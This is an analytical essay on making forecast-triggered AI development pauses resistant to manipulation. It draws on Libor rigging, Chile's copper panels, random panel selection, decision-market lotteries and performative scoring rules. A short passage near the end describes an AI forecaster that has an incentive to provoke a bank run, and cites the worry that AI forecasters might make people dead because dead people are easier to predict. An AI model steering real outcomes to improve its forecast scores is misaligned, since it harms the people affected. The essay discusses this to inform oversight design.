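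One bank could still move the rate after trimming, though many people thought this was impossible. Eisl and colleagues use the Australian dollar rate on June 29, 2012 as an example. Seven banks answered, and the administrator dropped the highest and lowest answers. If the lowest bank had instead copied the highest bank's 4.03%, the administrator would have dropped one of the two 4.03% answers and kept the other. It would also have dropped the next-lowest bank's 3.99%, which it had originally kept. The average of the remaining five answers would have risen by 0.8 basis points.

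They repeated this exercise for every day from January 2005 to June 2012, to see how far the rate could have moved.

| Benchmark | Banks on the panel in June 2012 | Average effect of one bank | Average effect of three banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian dollar Libor | 7 | 1.13 basis points | 3.47 basis points |
| US dollar Libor | 18 | 0.45 basis points | 1.50 basis points |
| Euribor | 43 | 0.17 basis points | 0.54 basis points |

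Even a shift of 0.45 basis points would have been worth about €30 million at Deutsche Bank's figure of €68 million per basis point. Euribor, the euro version, was the hardest to move, although its administrator trimmed only 15% from each end. Here, a large panel helped more than heavy trimming. Replacing the trimmed mean with a median would have reduced the effect of a lie by only about a third.

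Trimming doesn't produce honest answers in the theoretical work either. *Libor rate manipulation & optimal design* models banks with publicly known biases and an administrator who uses a trimmed mean, and each bank still shifts its answer away from what it privately knows. Subtracting the shifts afterwards may not solve the problem, because a bank that expects the administrator to subtract five points can add another five.

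It was also very hard to catch a bank lying. Most banks on the two Libor panels had their answers trimmed about half the time, sometimes for being too high and sometimes for being too low, so a false answer looked much like an ordinary one. Investigators built their cases from emails and phone calls. In 2012, American regulators fined Barclays $200 million for attempted manipulation and false reports, and UBS agreed to a penalty of $1.5 billion. Forecasts of AI disasters vary even more than borrowing costs, and nobody has a true figure to compare them with. The forecasts alone will therefore provide little evidence of collusion, so a panel administrator who wants to detect it should keep records of members' contacts with interested parties.

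The Wheatley Review, which the British government commissioned in 2012, concluded that keeping Libor unchanged was not viable and favoured reform, including a requirement that banks keep records of real transactions to support the rates they submitted. Regulators eventually abandoned the panels. The last banks stopped submitting dollar rates in June 2023, and the main replacement is an average calculated from actual overnight loans. This worked because banks borrow money every day. No record of transactions can replace a forecast of an unprecedented disaster, and the nearest equivalent would be to replace forecast triggers with evidence triggers.

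### What exclusion costs

Every bank on the dollar Libor panel had an interest in the rate, but an AI panel can at least leave interested forecasters out. Excluding all four interested forecasters from the invented panel gives a mean of 10.5%, which triggers the pause, and none of the four can change the mean.

But excluding only one side can decide the result. If the rule excludes the employees and keeps the advocates, the mean is 12% and the pause is triggered. If it excludes the advocates and keeps the employees, the honest mean is 9.75% and there is no pause. Developers would probably say that advocates are ideologues who should not sit on a scientific panel, and advocates would say that employees, unlike them, have money at stake. A government that accepted only one of these arguments would be choosing the outcome, even if it changed no forecasts.

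Exclusion also gives a forecaster with a hidden interest more influence, because the pool is smaller. If the independent who believes 15% has a hidden interest and says 1%, while the others answer honestly, the mean of all ten forecasts falls by 1.4 points, but the mean of the six independents' forecasts falls by 2.3. A strict rule also gives people more reason to hide their shares, since disclosing them means losing their seat.

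The biggest drawback of excluding interested forecasters is losing what they know. Suppose the two employees really know that the risk is 30%, while the six independents still say 10.5%. At a threshold of 12%, excluding the employees would prevent a pause that everyone's honest answers would have triggered. How serious this is depends on how much insiders know that outsiders don't.

### Who forecasts AI well

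The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is one of the few direct comparisons of experts with skilled outsiders. It collected forecasts from 169 people, some experts in subjects such as AI and biosecurity, the others superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* describes the answers to the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved by 2025.

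The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI. Four questions covered AI's scores on three benchmarks and when it would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, the experts gave a probability of 24.6% to what happened, and the superforecasters 9.7%. For the gold medal by 2025, the figures were 8.6% and 2.3%. Both groups forecast poorly, but a panel of superforecasters alone would have done worse.

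Across all subjects, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. The experts were too optimistic about green technology. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and green hydrogen, but this made them more accurate only on AI. They may have understood AI better, or they may just have been enthusiastic about technology at a time when AI happened to advance quickly.

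More recent evidence also favours people close to the field. In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), with 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and AI policy. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares some of LEAP's forecasts, including Todd's own, with 18 months of results. Most forecasters expected AI systems to manage three-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and the systems did so in April. Todd expected more progress than most on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, and predicted a score of 32% by the end of 2026, but AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

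According to Todd, superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054, but it did so in less than two years. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. When they said something would happen in six months, six to 18 months would have been a fairly accurate forecast. *AI 2027*, a scenario by a group that now wants to pause AI development, was also among the more accurate forecasts. Events have moved 70 to 90% as fast as it described.

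So a rule excluding company leaders and pause advocates would have removed some of the best forecasters of AI progress and kept some of the worst. This is the strongest evidence against excluding interested forecasters altogether.

Todd's comparison is limited because it mixes formal forecasts, surveys and public remarks, and doesn't score them all on the same questions. Company leaders also had a commercial reason to say that AI would improve quickly, which happened to be true. If a panel asked them for the chance that their own products would cause a disaster, they would have a commercial reason to give a low number, and a good record on predicting progress wouldn't show whether they had resisted that incentive.

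The correlations between participants' accuracy on the tournament's 38 questions and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero, so the tournament also doesn't show that people who forecast progress well judge the danger well. But the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's. A designer who isn't sure whom to believe can therefore gain quite a lot of accuracy by pooling forecasts.

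### Insiders as witnesses

A forecasting panel could treat employees and advocates as a court treats a defendant, who can testify but can't sit on the jury. They would submit evidence and answer questions, and only people without a large stake would give forecasts that count.

For example, the panel's administrator might first ask the six independents for their forecasts, which average 10.5%. The two employees would then describe what they have seen of the unreleased model, and the advocates would point out what the company had failed to test. The independents could question both pairs before giving a final forecast. If the employees explain honestly why they believe the risk is 30%, and each independent moves a third of the way towards that figure, the mean rises to 17%, whereas it would have stayed at 10.5% if the panel had excluded the employees without hearing from them.

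Testimony has a great advantage over a forecast because parts of it can be proved false. Nobody can show that an employee who says the risk is 1% really believes it is 30%. But if she says that the model failed every test of biological knowledge in October, an auditor can check the results, and a court can punish her for lying. Employees would need protection from retaliation and from confidentiality agreements, and the independents would need to know the subject well enough to ask good questions.

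An insider can still mislead the panel by carefully choosing which true things to tell it. The employees' false forecast of 1% would have lowered the mean by 1.3 points, and a persuasive presentation that lowered each independent forecaster's estimate by 1.3 points would have the same effect. Hearing both sides helps when the advocates know what to ask, but it helps little when only the company knows what happened.

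AI forecasters might make this influence easier to measure. Alexander notes that a team of human superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks to answer a question. But an administrator can ask an AI forecaster the same question many times, with and without one witness's evidence, and see how much that evidence changes the forecast. If one company's testimony lowers the forecast from 14% to 8%, the auditors know to check that company's claims first.

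The administrator could also record the insiders' forecasts but leave them out of the pool. The insiders would have less reason to lie, because their forecasts would have less direct effect. A large gap between their forecasts and the independents' would be a reason to ask more questions. For example, if the employees say 30% and the independents say 10%, the panel has probably missed something.

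### Weights that forecasters earn

A designer could give more weight to forecasters who have been right before, instead of judging them by their interests. This can help a great deal. In the Metaculus contest described earlier, a team of the ten best bots almost matched the professionals, while a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points a question, according to Wilson.

An interested forecaster can exploit such weights. Suppose the two employees earn double weight by predicting AI release dates, which they do very well because their company sets the dates. If everyone is honest, the panel's weighted mean forecast for the serious incident is 10.5%. If the employees instead say 1%, the mean falls to 8.3%, a drop of 2.2 points, compared with 1.3 points under equal weights. The employees have used the influence they gained on harmless questions to distort the forecast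 that matters, much as the credit rating agencies used their reputations.

Weighting forecasters by their scores on disaster questions would make things worse, because disasters are rare. After one year without an incident, a member who gave a 1% chance of one would have a Brier score of 0.0001, and a member who gave 8% would have 0.0064. If weights were inversely proportional to these scores, the first member would count 64 times as much as the second. A member who had honestly said 19% would have almost no weight. The members with the lowest forecasts would dominate the panel until an incident happened.

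A cap would prevent the worst of this. For example, a good record might earn a forecaster at most one and a half times the ordinary weight, and interested forecasters might earn no extra weight. It also makes sense to use past accuracy as an entry test, so that the panel rejects poor forecasters and gives everyone who passes equal weight. This loses some accuracy on ordinary questions, but the tournament's near-zero correlations suggest that it may lose little on the question that triggers a pause.

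### Chile's independent panels

For more than two decades, Chile has used outside forecasters to limit government spending. Its budget rule sets spending according to the revenue the government would collect if the economy were on its long-term trend and copper sold at its long-term price. A minister who wants to spend more would want high forecasts of both, so the forecasts come from two panels of outside experts, one for copper and one for the economy.

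Chile's current rules are in a finance ministry decree, *Aprueba metodología, procedimiento y publicación del cálculo del Balance Estructural* (Ministerio de Hacienda, 2026). Anyone with a suitable degree and enough experience can join a public register. When a panel needs members, an independent fiscal council proposes candidates, and the finance minister uses its list to bring each panel up to at least twenty. Members are unpaid and serve in a personal capacity. They normally leave after six years in a row and can return two years later. The minister can replace a member who keeps making large errors, but must first ask for the council's opinion.

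Ministers, legislators, civil servants and employees of state companies can't serve, although academics at state universities can. The decree doesn't bar people who work for private mining companies. Frankel (2011), in *Una solución a la prociclicidad fiscal*, writes that the copper panel drew its members from mining companies, banks, research centres and universities.

Each member of the copper panel forecasts the price for each of the next ten years and explains their reasoning. The budget office averages each member's ten figures, drops the highest and lowest of these averages, and averages the rest. It publishes every forecast with its reasons, but not who gave it. Anonymity protects members from pressure but also hides how those from mining companies answered.

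The September 2026 results, in Dipres' *Acta Resultados del Comité Consultivo del Precio de Referencia del Cobre 2026* (2026), show that one member can move the result only slightly. The 24 forecasts ranged from 415 to 631 cents a pound, and the trimmed mean was 537. If the highest forecaster had submitted zero, the trimmed mean would have fallen by about 10 cents, or 1.8%, and no one else acting alone could have moved it further. Using the median would have limited the change to about 7 cents.

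According to Frankel, the copper panel's main test was the boom of 2003 to 2008, when politicians wanted to treat the high price as permanent and spend the money. The panel judged that most of the rise was temporary, so the government saved most of the money and built up a fund worth about 12% of GDP. This gave it money to spend when the price fell and a recession came.

Independent forecasters can still be badly wrong. In 2025 the copper panel put the long-term price at $4.38 a pound, and by May 2026 copper was selling for about $6.40, as La Segunda's *Copper at US$6.4* (2026) reports. The panel was forecasting a ten-year average, so one expensive year doesn't refute it, but four months later the new panel's estimate was more than a fifth higher. One member said nobody had anticipated how severe the accidents at large mines would be, and trimming can't correct an error that everyone makes.

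Sound forecasts also did not prevent structural deficits. Spending averaged 23.8% of GDP from 2008 to 2023, while structural revenue averaged 22%, according to Chile's fiscal council, the Consejo Fiscal Autónomo (2024). The panels determine how much revenue counts as structural, but the government still chooses its deficit target.

Until 2025, Chile's copper panel could consult Cochilco, the state copper commission, which knows the industry well. The government ended this on the fiscal council's advice, to avoid biasing the panel's estimates (Ministerio de Hacienda, 2025). Four Cochilco staff still attended the opening meeting. An AI panel that heard evidence from developers would find such bias harder to avoid, because it would have far fewer other sources.

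Chile's arrangement works partly because people outside the government, which has the clearest interest in a high forecast, also know about copper. Private mining companies know at least as much as the government, and they have no obvious reason to care which price the budget office uses. In AI, the people who know most about unreleased models work for the companies that a pause would stop. A government that copied Chile's rules would therefore have to exclude developers' employees as well as its own officials, and find another way to learn what those employees know. It would also have to decide who picks the panel. Chile's minister can't change a forecast but still has a say in who gives one, so a government might consider drawing the members by lot.

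## Choosing forecasters and actions at random

A forecast-triggered commitment can use a lottery to choose its forecasters, so that nobody knows in advance whom to influence. This is inexpensive and fairly safe. A lottery can also help choose the action, so that development sometimes continues despite an alarm and the regulator finds out how good the forecasts were. This second use has an elegant theory behind it, but it would be reckless for the most serious risks.

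### Drawing the panel by lot

Suppose a government keeps a list of 30 vetted forecasters. A few days before each forecast, it draws six at random and keeps their names secret until the forecasts are in. A developer has captured five of the 30. Of the 593,775 possible panels, 1,525 contain at least four captured members, so the chance of a captured majority is about 0.26%.

Drawing six forecasters by lottery from a pool of 30 gives a small panel roughly the protection of a large one. A developer that knew the six names in advance would need to win over only four people. Under the lottery, it would have to win over 18 of the 30 to have a better than even chance of a majority. Using all 30 forecasters would also keep five captured members from being a majority, but panel members may need to see trade secrets, and a company will object less to showing them to six people than to 30.

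Choosing forecasters at random protects the forecast only with a suitable pooling rule. There is a 70% chance that the draw includes at least one of the five captured forecasters, and one is enough to distort a mean. With a panel of six, the median is the average of the two middle answers, which three captured members can drag down. The chance of drawing three or more is 4.1%. With a panel of seven, the median is a single member's answer, and the chance of a captured majority is 0.58%.

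Small risks also add up over repeated draws. If the government drew a new panel of six every month for five years, the chance of at least one captured majority would be about 14%. Repeated draws would help pause advocates more than developers, because advocates could trigger a pause by capturing one month's panel, while a developer would have to capture every panel for as long as the danger lasted.

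Random selection can change the result even when every forecaster is honest. If all ten members of the invented panel answer honestly, their median is 11%, which triggers the pause. But if the government uses the median of five members drawn at random, that median falls below the 10% threshold in about 26% of the possible draws.

People must also be able to check that the draw was fair. The administrator could number the list, leave a sealed copy with a court, and use the winning numbers of a public lottery to pick the panel. Outsiders could not work out who was on the panel until the court opened the copy, and then anyone could check the selection.

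Some reviewers at computer science conferences similarly try to get assigned to a friend's paper, or to a rival's. *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments* (Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) presents an algorithm that limits the chance of any reviewer getting any particular paper. With that chance capped at 50%, the algorithm still achieved 90.8% of the best possible match between reviewers and papers on data from a 2018 conference. It could also keep close associates off the same paper without worsening the match. The organizers of a forecasting panel could copy this by never choosing two people with the same employer or funder.

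Random assignment can also make it harder to enforce a corrupt bargain. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (Xing and Brian, 2026) studies reviewers who meet on social media and agree to ask for each other's papers and praise them. If the conference assigns papers partly at random, a reviewer who doesn't get his partner's paper may have broken the deal or just been unlucky, and the partner can't tell which. A developer that bribes people on the list will similarly have trouble enforcing the deal if the government publishes the forecasts without names, because it can't easily tell whether those who were drawn kept their word. It will also pay many people who are never drawn.

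### Who controls the list

Figure skating tried both randomness and anonymity after a French judge at the 2002 Winter Olympics said her national federation had pressured her to vote for a Russian pair. Under the new system, described in Scientific American's *Figure Skating Scoring Found to Leave Too Much to Chance*, 12 anonymous judges marked each performance and a computer randomly picked nine whose marks would count.

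It doesn't seem to have worked. *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?* (Zitzewitz, 2012) measured how much skaters gained from having a judge from their own country. This advantage rose by about 20% after the first reforms, though the increase could have been due to chance. The random selection also changed results. At the 2006 world championships, the silver and bronze medallists in pairs would have swapped places if every judge's marks had counted.

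The skating lottery was much weaker than a draw of six from 30, because every judge on the panel had a 75% chance of counting. National federations also still chose the judges. Zitzewitz had found in earlier work that skating federations tended to pick the judges who had favoured their own country most, while in ski jumping a central body picked those who had favoured their own country least. Whoever controls the list of AI forecasters could likewise fill it with allies, so that even a fair draw would select them.

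A lottery also can't correct a bias that the whole list shares. If all 30 forecasters underestimate the risk by three points, so will every panel. This is a particular problem with AI forecasters, because 30 evaluators might all run on models from three companies. Abaluck wants to hide from developers which models are judging them, and a secret draw would help, but with only three suppliers a developer could guess the right one fairly often.

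### Random questions and audits

The best evidence for random checks comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories must hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that under the usual system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as below the legal limit, many of them only just below it.

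Their experiment covered 473 plants. For half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central fund. Another agency repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended on their accuracy. False reports of compliance fell by 80%, and the plants then polluted less. The experiment tested all these changes together, so it can't show how much the random checks achieved alone.

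Random audits of forecasters would have to examine their reasoning, because an auditor can't measure the probability of an AI disaster the way one can remeasure a chimney's smoke. The auditor would check whether the forecaster read the test results she cites, whether she has been in touch with the developer, and whether her written argument supports a probability close to the one she gave. The auditor could also give the same evidence to another forecaster and ask both to explain any large difference between their forecasts.

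The fines would have to be large. Suppose auditors examine one forecast in five and can prove misconduct in half of the dishonest ones they examine. An employee with $400,000 at stake, whose lie has a 10% chance of preventing a pause, gains $40,000 on average by lying. Her chance of being caught is also 10%, so the fine must exceed $400,000 to deter her. Fines should punish false statements and hidden contacts, but never unusual forecasts. If forecasters could be fined for unusual forecasts, honest ones would be afraid to disagree with the others.

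Choosing questions at random also saves effort. *Random Selection* (Abramowicz, 2021) proposes paying compensation for climate change through a system that fully evaluates only a small random selection of claims. A regulator could ask a panel 20 questions about different kinds of incident and audit the reasoning behind two. All 20 should still count towards the trigger, because a draw might miss the one that matters. Lying on every question would cost an employee only about $980 in expected accuracy rewards, so asking many questions wouldn't be enough to stop her. But a developer would find it harder to prepare a misleading case on 20 subjects than on one.

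### How random actions make honest forecasts pay

Choosing the action at random addresses forecasters' temptation, described earlier, to steer the regulator towards whichever option will earn them the best score. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, the regulator gives every option some chance of being chosen, then divides each forecaster's score by the chance it had given the chosen option.

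To see why this works, write *d* for the chance that the regulator chooses an option and *s* for the score a forecaster expects on that option. She receives *s*/*d* with probability *d*, so the option adds

*d* × (*s*/*d*) = *s*

to her expected score. The *d* cancels out, and she gains nothing by changing it. All she can do is make *s* as large as possible for each option, and under a proper scoring rule she does that by being honest. Chen and colleagues also prove the converse: if some option has no chance of being chosen, no scoring formula can make honesty strictly best.

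In the earlier example of two safety plans, a forecaster earned nothing by being honest but could expect to earn $400 by falsely raising plan B's forecast from 9% to 11% so that the regulator adopted plan A. Now suppose the regulator adopts the plan with the lower forecast 95% of the time and the other plan 5% of the time.

| | Honest report | False report |
|---|---|---|
| If the regulator adopts plan A | 5% chance of $8,000 | 95% chance of $421 |
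| If the regulator adopts plan B | 95% chance of $0 | 5% chance of losing $80 |
| Expected total | $400 | $396 |

(The dollar amounts are averages, since her score also depends on whether an incident happens.) She now earns slightly more by being honest. According to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), forecasters don't need to know the exact odds, as long as they trust that every option has some chance of being chosen.

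### A pause with a 5% exception

A pause trigger could use the same method. When the pooled forecast reaches 10%, the regulator orders a pause with 95% probability and otherwise lets development continue. Scores from the cases where development continues after the trigger are multiplied by 20. The panel forecasts only what happens if development continues, so the regulator never has to order a pause at random when the forecast is below 10%.

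Suppose each forecaster earns $10,000 times one minus her Brier score. A forecaster who says 12% gets nothing if the pause goes ahead. If development continues after an alarm, she gets $197,120 if there is no incident and $45,120 if there is one. If she really believes the chance is 12%, her expected pay is $8,944, the same as if development were certain to continue.

The obvious objection is that the lottery runs the risk the pause was meant to avoid. If the chance of an incident is 12%, continuing 5% of the time leaves a 0.6% chance of one. If a pause costs $10 billion and would certainly prevent an incident that does $100 billion of damage, the lottery costs society an expected $100 million per alarm when the chance of an incident is 12%, and $1 billion when it is 30%. If the incident is human extinction, better scoring of forecasts could hardly justify the risk.

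The economist Robin Hanson, who proposed decision markets, suggests in *Decision Selection Bias* that an organisation should randomly reject about 5% of the changes it would otherwise have made. He thinks the organisation loses much less this way than by randomly making changes it didn't want. This is sensible when making no change is safe. With a pause trigger, however, the change is the pause, so rejecting it means continuing development that the panel has just called dangerous.

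The regulator could make the exception rarer, but the payments would grow. If the chance fell from 5% to 0.1%, scores would count 1,000 times over, and the most ten forecasters could earn between them after one alarm would rise from $2 million to $100 million. Even at 5%, only one alarm in 20 would produce a score, on average.

Few forecasters would be indifferent between a certain payment and a gamble with the same average payoff, although the theory assumes that they are. If there is no alarm, the forecaster who believes 12% can expect nearly $9,000 with little uncertainty, but if there is one, she will probably get nothing. Saying 9% instead of 12% costs her only $9 on average, so if her answer could determine whether there is an alarm, even a mild dislike of risk would give her a reason to keep her forecast below the threshold.

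She must also believe that the government will honour the lottery. She may doubt this, because a minister could have to announce that experts see a 30% chance of disaster but that the company may carry on because of a dice roll. Chen and colleagues admit that even a manager's promise to risk hiring the worse of two candidates would not be believable. If the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that the government will cancel the exception, her expected pay after an alarm falls by half, which gives her another reason not to raise one.

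The lottery does almost nothing to counter a forecaster's outside stake. Chen and colleagues assume that forecasters don't care which action the regulator takes. For an employee who would lose $10 million in a pause, the 5% exception reduces the stake to $9.5 million, while saying 1% instead of 8% still costs her about $49. *No, Futarchy Doesn't Have an EDT Flaw* describes a worse version, which refunds all bets unless the lottery decides, and the lottery decides on only one roll in 20. Without larger payouts on that roll, the same lie would cost her at most $2.45 on average.

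### Ways to avoid the lottery

*Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) lists other ways round the problem, including Boutilier's compensation rules, substitute outcomes that the decision can't affect, and zero-sum scoring between forecasters. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) develops the last of these by scoring each forecaster on her own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. Steering the regulator towards an easily predicted option no longer helps her, because it makes her rivals more accurate too.

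But in Hudson's main version, the decision-maker acts on the most favourable forecast for each option. For continued development, that would be the lowest forecast of risk, so one employee who said 1% could prevent the pause. Another version averages the forecasts of two people. Neither version deals with forecasters who care about the decision itself.

The regulator could also ask one expert what to do and pay her according to the outcome. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (2014), by Chen, Kash and colleagues, shows that this can work without a lottery. Suppose her pay falls by a millionth of society's losses. If she believes the risk is 12%, she expects to lose $12,000 if development continues and $10,000 if it pauses, so she recommends the pause. This works well for a disinterested expert, but if a pause would cost her $400,000 in shares, the $2,000 difference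 is too small to make her recommend it.

### Where random actions are tolerable

Lotteries make more sense for decisions that are small, frequent and reversible. A funder that turns down 100 safety research proposals a year could fund five of them at random. It would waste some money, but it would learn every year whether its reviewers can tell good proposals from bad ones.

A staged release might also be suitable. Suppose a company plans to offer a model to 1,000 vetted customers, and a high forecast of misuse would delay the release by two weeks. A regulator could waive the delay at random one time in ten and give the scores from those cases ten times the weight. The company could cut off access if something went wrong, which it couldn't do after publishing the model's weights. For small safeguards, the regulator could randomly require extra monitoring of some models that the panel considers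 safe. It could then score forecasts of how well the monitoring works without exposing anyone to more danger.

Some decisions may not need a deliberate lottery. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) describes a system for small loans in which the lender always picks the borrowers who seem most likely to repay. The lender's eventual decision is still uncertain while people are giving their forecasts, and that uncertainty replaces the lottery.

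### Random thresholds

A regulator can also draw the threshold at random. It might collect sealed forecasts and then publicly draw a number between 5% and 15%. If the pooled forecast is at least that high, the pause goes ahead. Unlike a threshold that stays secret, a publicly drawn one lets everyone check the result.

With a fixed threshold of 10%, a forecaster knows that 9% is low enough to count against a pause, much as Gujarat's auditors knew which readings were just within the law. If the threshold is random, she doesn't know whether 9% is low enough. But an employee who lowers the pooled forecast by 0.7 points still changes the decision 7% of the time, as long as the forecast is well inside the range of possible thresholds. If a pause would cost her $10 million, the lie is worth $700,000 to her on average, which is far more than it costs her and the same as when safeguards tighten gradually.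 Unlike gradual tightening, though, a random threshold also works for actions that can't be taken by degrees.

Random thresholds make some decisions arbitrary. A forecast of 6% would trigger a pause one time in ten, and a forecast of 14% would fail to trigger one just as often. A company stopped at 6% would complain if a rival had carried on at 12%. Regulators might therefore prefer to use random thresholds for audits or short delays, where an unlucky draw does little harm.

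A random threshold also lets the regulator score some alarming forecasts. At a pooled forecast of 12%, development continues 30% of the time, so the regulator can score the forecasts in those cases and divide the scores by 0.3. Above 15%, the pause always goes ahead, so the most alarming forecasts still go unscored.

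## Scoring forecasts when the triggered action prevents the outcome

When a forecast triggers a pause, nobody finds out what would have happened without it. Suppose a forecaster says there is a 30% chance of a serious incident if development continues. Development is paused and no incident occurs. If the regulator scores her as though development had continued, she gets a Brier score of 0.3² = 0.09, and a colleague who said 2% gets 0.0004. Lower scores are better, so the colleague looks 225 times as accurate. But both of them should have expected no incident once the pause began, so the absence of one doesn't show who was right about the risk of continuing. A regulator that kept scores this way would gradually come to trust forecasters who dismiss the risk.

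The regulator could instead cancel the question whenever a pause goes ahead. This is fair to the forecaster who honestly said 30%, but it also protects people who raise false alarms. In an earlier example, a pause advocate who believed the risk was 14% and said 40% lost an expected $676. If his answer helps trigger the pause, the regulator cancels the question and he loses nothing. An employee who says 1% to prevent a pause gets no such protection, because if she succeeds, development continues and the regulator scores her forecast.

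Some forecasts go unscored for other reasons. A question about pandemics over the next century will have an answer, but too late to pay anyone who forecast it. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that makes long-range forecasts itself, lists weak incentives for accuracy as one reason past long-range forecasts are hard to learn from. *Save 2050* (2026) proposes settling distant questions in stages, as futures exchanges settle traders' gains and losses every day. Nearer-term indicators and the consensus of later forecasters would stand in for the final answer. On questions about human extinction, a forecaster can collect her reward only if humanity survives, so she always earns the most by answering 0%.

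Abaluck's sample question avoids both problems because its deadline is about a year away and it concerns a disaster that most people would survive. But if a pause succeeded, there would still be no outcome to score forecasts against.

### Forecasts that change their own outcome

A regulator can avoid cancelled questions by asking whether there will be an incident within a year, whether or not development pauses. But a threshold for triggering the pause can make it impossible to answer correctly. Suppose the risk is 30% if development continues and 1% if it pauses, and a forecast of 10% or more triggers the pause. Any forecast of 10% or more then lowers the risk to 1%, and any forecast below 10% leaves it at 30%, so no forecast can match the actual risk.

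*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a similar example from the Covid pandemic, in which governments impose social distancing if the forecast chance of many cases is above 50%, and the distancing prevents those cases. The paper also mentions that forecasters could avoid the problem by forecasting over a period so short that new health measures hardly have time to work. For AI, that would mean scoring forecasts of the next few days, when a disaster is so unlikely that the scores would be almost uninformative.

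Scoring also distorts the forecaster's incentives. If her answer alone decides whether there is a pause, she does best by saying exactly 10%, the lowest forecast that triggers it. Her expected Brier score is then 0.018, compared with 0.094 for saying 30% and about 0.25 for saying slightly under 10%. If she expects other people to trigger the pause anyway, she does best by saying 1%, but if everyone reasons this way, there is no pause.

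Other forecasts come true only because people act on them. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers withdraw their money if the forecast frightens them. When the AI puts the chance at *p*, the real chance becomes

*p* − 1.5 × (*p* − 0.1) × (*p* − 0.6) × (*p* − 0.9).

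Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are each correct once readers have seen them. But a forecaster who wanted only a good Brier score would say 100%, which by this formula makes a run 94.6% likely. Her expected score would then be 0.054, better than the 0.09 she would get for honestly saying 10%. She has a reason to cause a run even though she has no stake in the bank, because a near-certain event is easy to predict. Hudson mentions the extreme version of this worry about AI forecasters, which is that "a dead human is much more predictable than a live one".

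A panel might think a company's next model looks dangerous and forecast a 90% chance that it won't be released this year. If the government blocks the release in response, the panel will appear to have been right, even though nobody has learned whether the model was dangerous.

Better scoring rules can help only in some cases. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no questions, a designer can make the best-paying forecast almost correct once published, if small changes in the forecast have limited effects on the outcome. A trigger breaks this condition, because moving the forecast from 9.9% to 10% can stop an industry. The rules are also impractical when they have to be very precise, because they might pay an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near one probability and a few cents near another. For questions with three or more possible outcomes, no scoring rule can give the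 same guarantee. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also finds that proper scoring rules can reward manipulation, although a simple class of other rules prevents it in his model.

### Questions that count only if development continues

Asking a conditional question makes a correct forecast possible again. A forecast of a 30% chance of an incident *if development continues* can remain true whatever the regulator does. Boeken and colleagues prove that a correct forecast is guaranteed to exist only if the condition blocks every route by which the forecast could affect the outcome. For AI, the condition that development continues may not block every route, since an alarming forecast could make a company more careful even without a pause.

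Scoring a conditional forecast only when its condition holds can bias honest forecasts downwards. Suppose a company is about to test a new model. There is an even chance that the results will be alarming, in which case the risk is 20% and the regulator will pause development. Otherwise, the risk is 2% and development will continue. The risk of continuing whatever the tests show is therefore 11%, which is above a threshold of 10%. But if the regulator scores forecasts only when development continues, the forecaster gets the best expected score by saying 2%.

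*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes the same problem with mask mandates. Governments are most likely to require masks when many people are dying, so a forecaster may expect more deaths if there is a mandate, even if she is sure that masks save lives. The paper proposes asking what would happen if the policy began immediately and everything else stayed the same. This makes the question clear, but the scores would still come only from cases where the regulator let development continue. The regulator should therefore decide soon after the forecast, before much new evidence arrives.

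The payment for a cancelled question also affects forecasters' incentives. Suppose forecasters earn $10,000 times one minus their Brier score. If a cancelled question pays nothing, a forecaster gives up about $9,000 by raising an alarm that stops development. If it pays the full $10,000, she can never expect to earn more by letting development continue.

A fee of $9,100 works much better, because that is what an honest forecaster would expect to earn if she believed the risk was exactly 10%. Suppose her answer decides whether there is a pause. If she believes the risk is 2%, she can expect $9,804 by saying so, so she loses $704 if she triggers a pause with a false alarm. If she believes the risk is 30%, she would have to say less than 10% to keep development going and could then expect only about $7,500, so she is better off raising the alarm and taking the fee.

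A fee can therefore make a forecaster lose money by raising a false alarm. But the fee is the same whether she says 11% or 90%, so she could exaggerate to distort the mean of several forecasts, and losing $704 would not deter a campaigner who badly wants a pause. The right fee also depends on the threshold. If the regulator kept the $9,100 fee but lowered the threshold to 5%, a forecaster who believed the risk was 4% could expect $9,616 by being honest and would lose $516 by raising an alarm. One who believed it was 6% could expect about $9,435 by saying slightly under 5%, instead of the $9,100 fee, so she would have a reason to understate the risk.

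Hudson's zero-sum scoring, which compares forecasters with one another, gives them some reason not to lie too much about the option the regulator rejects. A rival who disagrees could gain by getting the regulator to choose that option and then proving them wrong, but only if her forecast can change the decision. If nine members of a ten-person panel say 60% and she says 0%, the mean is 54%, which is still high enough to trigger the pause, so her forecast is never tested.

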